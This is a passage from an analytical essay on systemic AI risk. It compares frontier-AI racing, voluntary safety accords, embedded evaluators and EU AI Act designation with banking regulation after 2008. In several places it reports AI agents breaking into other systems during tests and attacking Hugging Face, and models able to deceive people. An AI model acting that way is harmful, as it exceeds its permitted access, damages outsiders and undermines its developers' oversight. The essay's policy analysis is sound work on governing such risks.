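At 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases more favorably than average. Developers who train models to please users may therefore encourage dependence without intending to.

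These figures need some caution. Anthropic employed two of the four researchers, and another Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also measures what happens to individuals in single conversations, so a country could lose control of its army to AI without changing these percentages. Many people could also take bad relationship advice without parliament working any less well.

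*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to try to estimate how long a society would have before human capacity declined past the point of recovery. In the simulation, governments keep moving money and experts from long-term problems to visible crises, and delegate more to AI as their own abilities decline. Capacity passes that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers are weak evidence because they depend on assumed parameters. The model also has the fault that Jedlička criticises, since each part of the decline speeds up the next.

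### What could take the place of a crash

A bank run exposes a bank's hidden weakness when depositors demand money it does not have. Collateral calls did something similar to AIG in 2008. People who are slowly losing influence have no comparable way to test how much they have left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, in the armed forces, this decline may be too subtle to notice before people have given up authority. It suggests tracking the same measurements over time, but researchers would not know what level was dangerous because there is no earlier case for comparison.

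Institutions can still respond to a financial crash that comes late, as legislatures did after 2008 by holding inquiries and passing new laws. In gradual disempowerment, the institutions that would have to respond have lost their ability to act. Kasirzadeh's triggering event would get attention, but by her definition society could not recover from it.

Jedlička suggests a different kind of break, in which people's expectations of AI set off unrest before the technology arrives, just as depositors' fears can bring down a sound bank. He calls such a sudden upheaval a "social singularity". Mass strikes or a political revolt could force governments to confront the loss of influence while people still had some. But public alarm is an unreliable warning system, because protesters might stop a harmless use of AI in hospitals and overlook a dangerous one in the security services.

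Governments could also create small tests on purpose. A benefits office might turn off its AI for a random sample of cases each month, have officials decide them, and record whether the officials can still do so and whether anyone acts on their decisions. That would test the practical ability to challenge and change decisions, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as the core of human influence. It would also keep officials in practice. Sahoo would go further and permanently reserve some important decisions for people, because the capacity to deliberate fades when nobody uses it. Both measures make an organisation slower than rivals without them, so a government or firm that adopted them when others did not would be under pressure to drop them.

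## The race between AI developers and the 2026 proposals to slow it

In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, which banks were making on increasingly easy terms. Prince expected trouble when money ran short, but a bank that stopped early would have lost business to its rivals. Henry Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoirs that Prince had asked a few weeks earlier whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. Prince resigned that November, after Citigroup announced heavy losses on mortgage securities.

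Leading AI developers now describe their position in much the same way. Thousands of organisations could bring about gradual disempowerment without speaking to each other, but there are so few frontier developers that their chief executives can answer one another on social media. An agreement among them to slow down is therefore at least conceivable, and in 2026 several said they favoured slowing down.

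### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for preventing its models from causing a catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

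Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February. This version separates what the company plans to do from what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes in the policy that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", of which the tragedy of the commons is one example, and that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

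People disagree about how firm Anthropic's earlier promise to delay was. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side points to escape clauses in earlier explanations of such policies. The other finds it odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only if rivals delayed too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he thinks withdrawing them openly is more honest than quietly breaking them.

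One developer's restraint could still reduce the risk, even though the risk depends on several developers. If six companies each add to a danger, the danger is smaller when one of them stops. Anthropic therefore needs a further claim to justify dropping the pledge. It could argue that rivals would do whatever it refrained from doing, which would leave the risk unchanged, or that less careful companies would take the lead, which would make the risk worse.

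In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), relies mainly on the claim about less careful rivals. He says the company was founded on the idea that it could lower the overall risk by building AI carefully, compared with a world in which it did not exist. This goes further than the no-difference objection, because it implies that stopping would do harm. Prince could hardly have made a similar claim that Citigroup's takeover loans made other banks safer. Amodei's argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. The break-ins by its own models cast some doubt on whether it is.

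### The race as a game between two firms

Two AI developers may both race even if both would prefer to slow down, as an invented example shows. Each decides whether to race or slow down for a year. If they move at the same pace, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the slower one earns $4 billion. Each firm that races also causes expected damage of $40 billion, of which $4 billion falls on each developer and $32 billion on outsiders. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

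| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 10, B: 10, outsiders: 0 | A: 0, B: 12, outsiders: −32 |
| A races | A: 12, B: 0, outsiders: −32 | A: 2, B: 2, outsiders: −64 |

A earns $2 billion more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and earn $2 billion each, although they could have had $10 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose far more than the two firms combined and have no say in whether the firms race, so the race has the originator-victim asymmetry that was missing when 1,000 firms harmed only their own owners.

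Now suppose A knows that B will race. If A slows down anyway, it loses $2 billion but spares outsiders $32 billion, so it can't truthfully say that slowing down alone would change nothing.

The second claim would be true if one racing firm were enough to cause all the damage. Some AI dangers are like this. If a model can teach amateurs to make a biological weapon, only one careless developer needs to release it. Accidents are different because each developer adds its own. OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had held them back, whatever Anthropic was doing. Even for dangers that one developer is enough to cause, Kagan's reply is persuasive because there are so few frontier developers.

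The result also changes if the firms play every year and each can see what the other did. Suppose each firm slows down for as long as the other does, and races for ever once the other has raced. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains $2 billion in the first year and loses $8 billion in every later year. Let d be the value it places today on a dollar it will earn next year. Keeping to the arrangement pays if

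10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 2d/(1 − d)

which holds when d is at least 0.2. Even a very impatient firm would keep its word. If the other firm needs two years to notice the cheating, however, d has to be at least 0.45. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when outsiders can check what each company is doing. It is harder with more firms, since any one of them can set off the race again.

All of this assumes there will be a next round. If a firm could use a one-year head start to have its AI build far better AI, its rivals might never catch up, and their threat to race later would not deter it. Amodei cites AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down, but that ability also makes an agreement to slow down less stable.

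Customers and employees can change the payoffs too. If $3 billion of business moved from a firm that raced alone to its slower rival, the racer would earn $9 billion and the slower firm $3 billion. Each firm would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

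The strength of the effect is uncertain because the evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also admits that a company has more influence on others when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. That may be a bad trade if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate.

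### Pauses, a letter and an essay

Some developers stopped parts of their work in 2026 after the break-ins during AI tests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

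These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals, but they don't refute Anthropic's reasoning in February. Each company was repairing faults in its own systems, and a developer whose agents are attacking strangers has legal and commercial reasons to stop. Slowing the whole frontier means holding back models that seem to be working well, and a company that does this alone gives up much more.

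Employees of AI companies called for an industry-wide effort in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei linked to the letter and used its title for his own goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a warning. He estimates that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, but the essay does not derive this estimate from data.

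Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
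2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would directly slow anyone. Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace. This fits the repeated game, in which a player gains more from cheating the longer it stays hidden.

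Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about AI that builds better AI, since that happens inside the companies.

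Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own model and implied that the industry need not slow down. His position amounts to assuming that an industry is safe if each company in it is safe, as bank regulators did before 2008.

Even the supporters committed to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up development. Investors who pay for growth are unlikely to welcome a long delay.

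### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. The companies promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including controls to stop them from breaking into other systems
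- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's starting belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant positive step.

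The accord is microprudential. If the companies keep to it, each should have fewer accidents. But none of its four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model, so it leaves the incentives in the two-firm game almost unchanged. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

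### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Large American banks have government examiners working in their offices all year. Amodei cited these examiners in September as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic made the same comparison in October, when it let in a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports Anthropic's reasoning that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators place people inside to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect.

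| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The bank must admit them by law | None; Anthropic admits them voluntarily |
| Access | The bank's books and records | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Pay | A public agency employs them, and large banks pay fees they cannot refuse | METR employs them |
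| Secrecy | Their findings are confidential | METR can publish, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Power to order changes | Their agency can issue binding orders and fines | None |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports most of these terms for METR. The six staff have office space and company hardware. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and they can publicly object to redactions they consider excessive, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

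Evaluators' freedom to publish was hard to win. Amodei had promised in September that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The episode suggests that an evaluator's position is weak when the company it examines can choose another evaluator.

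Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it for money. METR seems well placed to meet this condition, as it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It may be harder for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because it is a consulting firm with its own AI business.

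Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Krell's firm works in AI security and may gain from demand for more testing, but his point about numbers is reasonable.

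A less obvious weakness is that risks shared by several companies are harder to detect. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) explains in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* that the Fed examines individual banks but also conducts macroprudential oversight, which covers risks to the financial system as a whole. METR's team works behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic cannot see what it learns. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for anyone to notice that several developers have the same fault or are all taking the same shortcut to keep up.

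Barr cites research finding that closely supervised banks are safer than their peers and just as profitable, and that enforcement actions are associated with lower systemic risk. He is defending his own agency's work, and such studies cannot easily separate the effect of supervision from other differences between banks. Still, the findings are some evidence that oversight need not ruin a company's business.

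The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervisors can have access to a company and still not prevent its collapse. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Barr and published that April, found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had underestimated them and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review also blamed weaker rules and a change in supervisory policy that made staff slower to act.

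Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks. If METR finds a serious fault, it can tell Anthropic and the public, but somebody else has to act. Publication may work better for AI than for banks, where news of a weakness can start a run. An AI developer has no depositors who might withdraw their money, and customers or legislators could put pressure on it. But a company in a close race may be reluctant to stop for a warning it can dispute. Silicon Valley Bank's managers were slow to respond even to warnings they could not dispute.

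In June 2026 Amodei himself called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Yet in October critics attacked a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. One of them, Nathan Calvin, complained that the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes another remedy, which is to decide in advance what a warning will trigger, with safety buffers that tighten automatically when capabilities surge.

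### Antitrust law, foreign rivals and the position in December

Competition between developers also does a lot of good. It lowers prices, gives users a choice and may bring forward the medical advances that Amodei hopes for. More people would die if those advances were delayed, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown would therefore harm some people too, and they would be as hard to identify as the people it would save.

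For similar reasons, courts are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back. If the main developers agreed on how fast to release new models, the agreement would look much like a cartel that restricts supply. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Shared limits on speed, which would stop the race, are harder to justify than shared safety tests. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The accord offers little help, because a voluntary statement does not change antitrust law.

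Legislation would avoid this problem and bind companies that refused to join. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

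No American law can bind a Chinese developer. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Romero. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the plan would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, which gives China reason for suspicion. If American companies are nine months ahead, they could perhaps spend six of those months on safety without losing the lead. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger American dominance. If he is right, foreign competition is a weak excuse for refusing any delay, although it limits how long the delay can last.

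By the start of December 2026, companies and governments had made far more progress on inspecting AI developers than on slowing them down. METR was working inside Anthropic, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators in October. The United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which may help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit what either side builds. Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

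## Designating banks, technology suppliers and AI models as systemic

The six companies that signed the White House accord did so voluntarily. Under a designation regime, an authority names the firms or products that could harm a whole system, and the companies responsible must take on extra duties. Governments first did this to banks after 2008. They later extended the idea to other financial companies, to the technology suppliers that banks rely on and, in the European Union, to AI models. These regimes use very different tests for what counts as systemic.

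### The Basel score for banks

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of global systemically important banks. The 2026 list has 29 names, the same number as in 2025. The FSB bases the list on a score from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the main economies. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经, gives the score's five categories as size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Thirteen indicators measure these categories.

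Each category counts for a fifth of the score. For each one, supervisors work out the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent. Take an invented bank with 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its links, 4% of its hard-to-replace services, 5% of its complexity and 1% of its cross-border business. Its score is

(300 + 200 + 400 + 500 + 100) / 5 = 300

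A bank with a score of at least 130 normally goes on the list. It must then hold extra capital. Supervisors set the amount as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones.

| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
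| 330–429 | 2% | 5, including BNP Paribas and Citigroup |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

If the invented bank's share of complexity rises from 5% to 7%, its score becomes 340 and its extra capital requirement increases from 1.5% to 2%. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold another $2.5 billion of capital. BNP Paribas moved up the same step in 2026 and has until January 2028 to comply. According to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), supervisors try to keep the top step empty, to discourage banks from growing into it. The Federal Reserve sets the figures for American banks itself, as Gandel (2026) notes in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

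Banks designated as systemic must also prepare plans for winding themselves down and issue bonds that authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank is close to failing.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities set aside its wind-down plan and arranged a takeover by UBS with state guarantees. That month, US regulators declared the failure of Silicon Valley Bank a systemic risk so they could protect its uninsured depositors, although the bank had never been on the list.

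Because the score consists of shares, it also doesn't measure the overall level of risk. If every bank in the sample doubled its complex trading, no score would change. The fifty banks that owned the same bonds in the earlier example could all be too small for the list and still bring down the market together. Some banks also lower their scores by shrinking their figures just before the year-end count, so in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year.

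### MetLife and the American list of other companies

AIG was an insurance group, so a list of banks would not have included it. In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators under the Treasury secretary, and let it put financial companies that aren't banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It can do this if a company's financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. The members judge each company separately instead of using a score, and two-thirds of them, including the Treasury secretary, must agree.

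The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial as systemic in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued and won in March 2016. The judge found that the council had broken its own guidance by not assessing how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. It had assumed that MetLife was in distress and looked only at what would follow. She also held that the council should have considered what the designation would cost MetLife.

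Every regime of this kind must decide whether to consider how likely a company is to fail. If a company's failure would cost outsiders $400 billion, the expected harm is $400 million a year when the yearly chance of failure is 0.1%, but $4 billion when it is 1%. Ignoring that probability means treating a careful insurer like a reckless one, as MetLife complained. But those who estimated AIG's chance of failure in 2005 thought it was close to zero, so an authority that had to prove distress was likely would probably not have designated AIG in time. The Basel approach of ignoring probability is therefore easier to defend than it first looks when a designation aims to limit the damage from surprises.

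The other three names soon came off the list. GE Capital had sold more than half its assets by June 2016, which suggests that designation can persuade a company to shrink. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and the government had dropped its appeal against MetLife. In 2019 the council promised to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before designating any company, and to look first at risky activities across an industry. It withdrew that promise in 2023 but designated none before the administration changed in 2025. A proposal in 2026 would loosen the rules again. The council has not used its power successfully since 2013, and its ability to do so depends heavily on who is in office.

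### Critical suppliers

A bank that runs its accounts on Amazon's computers depends on a company that bank supervisors traditionally did not examine. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers need it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. They also count customers that depend on the supplier through another company.

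Once the authorities have named a supplier, one of them becomes its overseer. The overseer can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. The supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because the banks would have no other supplier to switch to.

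The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, IBM and SAP. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, and all three cloud businesses sell access to models, so the overseers can learn something about AI from them. But the authorities chose these companies mostly for the computing and data services that banks already depended on.

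The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier then has to test its resilience and report incidents to the financial regulators. The rules took effect in January 2025. That October, a failure at Amazon's cloud business cut off customers of several British banks, and Members of Parliament asked why the Treasury had not designated the company. The Treasury had still designated no suppliers in January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

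An AI developer could meet either test without a contract with any bank. Suppose 100 banks detect fraud with ten different products, and the makers of eight of them rent the same model. A fault in the model could reach most of the banks at once. DORA's rule on indirect reliance covers this, provided the banks know and record which model is inside the product, which is a demanding condition. The FSB said in October 2025 that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking AI and that dependence on outside suppliers was particularly hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

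### The Financial Stability Board's warnings of 2026

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the FSB's chair warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in markets as a whole. The chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, gave the warning in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He was especially worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He also asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

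The letter links AI to finance in more than one way. Attackers could use a model to break into a cloud company that hundreds of banks share, even if none of those banks uses AI. The cloud company is then the common exposure, and supervisors can deal with it under rules like DORA. If the banks themselves use a faulty model, the common exposure is instead its developer. According to a press release from the FSB (2026), Bailey was also concerned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares while optimism about AI kept prices high. Even if no model malfunctioned, a fall in AI shares could then force sales of other assets, much as falling house prices did in 2008.

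Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models as a priority. According to CNA's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, he wrote that many countries have no system for managing how companies deploy advanced models. The FSB cannot supply one because it coordinates financial authorities and has no power over AI developers.

In October the FSB followed with twelve practices for financial firms adopting AI, covering board duties and the management of each AI tool from its introduction to its retirement. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped its July guidance that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now stresses that agents do not reason like people. The advice is sensible but mostly microprudential. A bank that follows all twelve practices still can't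 tell how many other banks would lose the same model on the same day. Bailey has said that safe use of AI will be prominent on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad* (2026).

### AI models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks) and designates some of them as models "with systemic risk". The providers of these models have the heaviest duties. A provider is the company that offers a model, normally its developer.

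A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training needs about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

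6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just under the line. With 120 billion parameters it would be just over. The provider must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering such things as its abilities and how many businesses and people use it.

Article 55 gives the provider of a designated model four main duties:

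- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from intruders

These are broad, so a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. A provider that signs submits a general safety framework and then a report on each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and must justify the choice. This lets the rules keep up with the technology but makes it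 hard to prove that anyone has broken them.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are much stronger than the accord or METR's access to Anthropic.

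The Commission's AI Office does this work. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000. The Office also has no clear source of the computing power it would need to test the largest models.

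### Capability and connection

The Union's older definition of systemic risk, written for finance, starts from a disruption in a whole system. Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead begins with the model. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products companies build on it. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

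Hacker and colleagues object most to the word "specific". As they read the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. If an older model and a new one both invent a legal precedent in 2% of their answers, and millions of people rely on each, the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and so is not systemic, however many court cases go wrong. Newer models generally invent fewer facts, which makes the risk even harder to fit into the definition, although people may believe a fluent new model more readily.

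Because the test compares models with the most advanced ones, a model can also lose its systemic designation when rivals release better ones, even if just as many hospitals still use it. Banks move down the Basel list in a similar way when others grow faster, but a bank with a smaller share of the market usually does matter less to that market. The release of a better model doesn't make an older one safer.

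There are good reasons to put duties only on the most advanced models. The AI Office has few staff, small companies could not afford the work, and new dangers are likely to appear in those models first. Hacker and colleagues accept this, but want the law to state that it regulates only some sources of systemic risk. Supervisors already treat the Basel list this way, and don't assume that the world's thirtieth bank is harmless. The Commission can extend duties to a neglected model more easily if the law already recognizes that such a model can be systemic.

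Hacker and colleagues also doubt that an effect on the market should be required. Discrimination against job applicants distorts the labour market, but that is not the main thing wrong with it. They would delete the requirement and, until that happens, read "market" broadly enough to include people's fundamental rights.

Their interpretation also revives MetLife's argument. They hold that advanced abilities alone do not establish systemic risk, because a model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none. A provider could use this to contest its designation. The Commission would then have to judge whether the safeguards work before it had received the test results that designation is supposed to produce.

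### Links between models and harm from ordinary use

The regimes differ in which connections can lead to a designation.

| Test | Connections it counts | What happens if many small firms share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basel score | What a bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms | None of them is named |
| US council | A company's links to the rest of finance | The council can study the shared activity, but it designates companies one at a time |
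| DORA | Direct and indirect reliance on one supplier | The supplier behind them can be named |
| AI Act | The path from one model to the products built on it | The model behind them can be named if it is advanced enough |

The AI Act does cover the case where a single advanced model gives hundreds of products the same fault, because the model's provider has a duty to look for the problem. But ten providers might train ten smaller models on much the same data, each with half the computing at which the Act presumes a model to be systemic. Those models could fail the same people, as language models that screen résumés tend to do, and none would be presumed systemic. Hacker and colleagues call this multi-model risk. This category also includes failures that arise when agents from different companies react to one another, as trading programs did in 2010.

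The Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, accounts for reach better. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, however old their technology is. These companies must assess their services' effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights, so a search engine that shows AI-written answers has to consider how those answers affect public debate. The Act does not cover a model that companies use only internally, such as a hiring tool.

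Harm from many individually harmless uses is harder to address. The AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, and the Code lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features of a systemic risk. A conscientious provider could therefore investigate it. But suppose twenty providers each supply 5% of the AI that students use for homework, and together they weaken students' reasoning enough for employers to notice. Each provider has to assess its own model, and its compliance report might repeat the no-difference objection that withdrawing the model would change nothing because students would switch to another.

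The duty in Article 55 concerns risks at Union level, so the Commission could reply that a provider must also consider what others are doing, but no provider has the data to do that. An authority would have to take on the macroprudential task of combining the twenty reports and measuring the students itself. Hacker and colleagues propose that assessments should explicitly cover collective harm. Unless someone adds the assessments up, each of the twenty would probably report only a small effect.

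### Many hands

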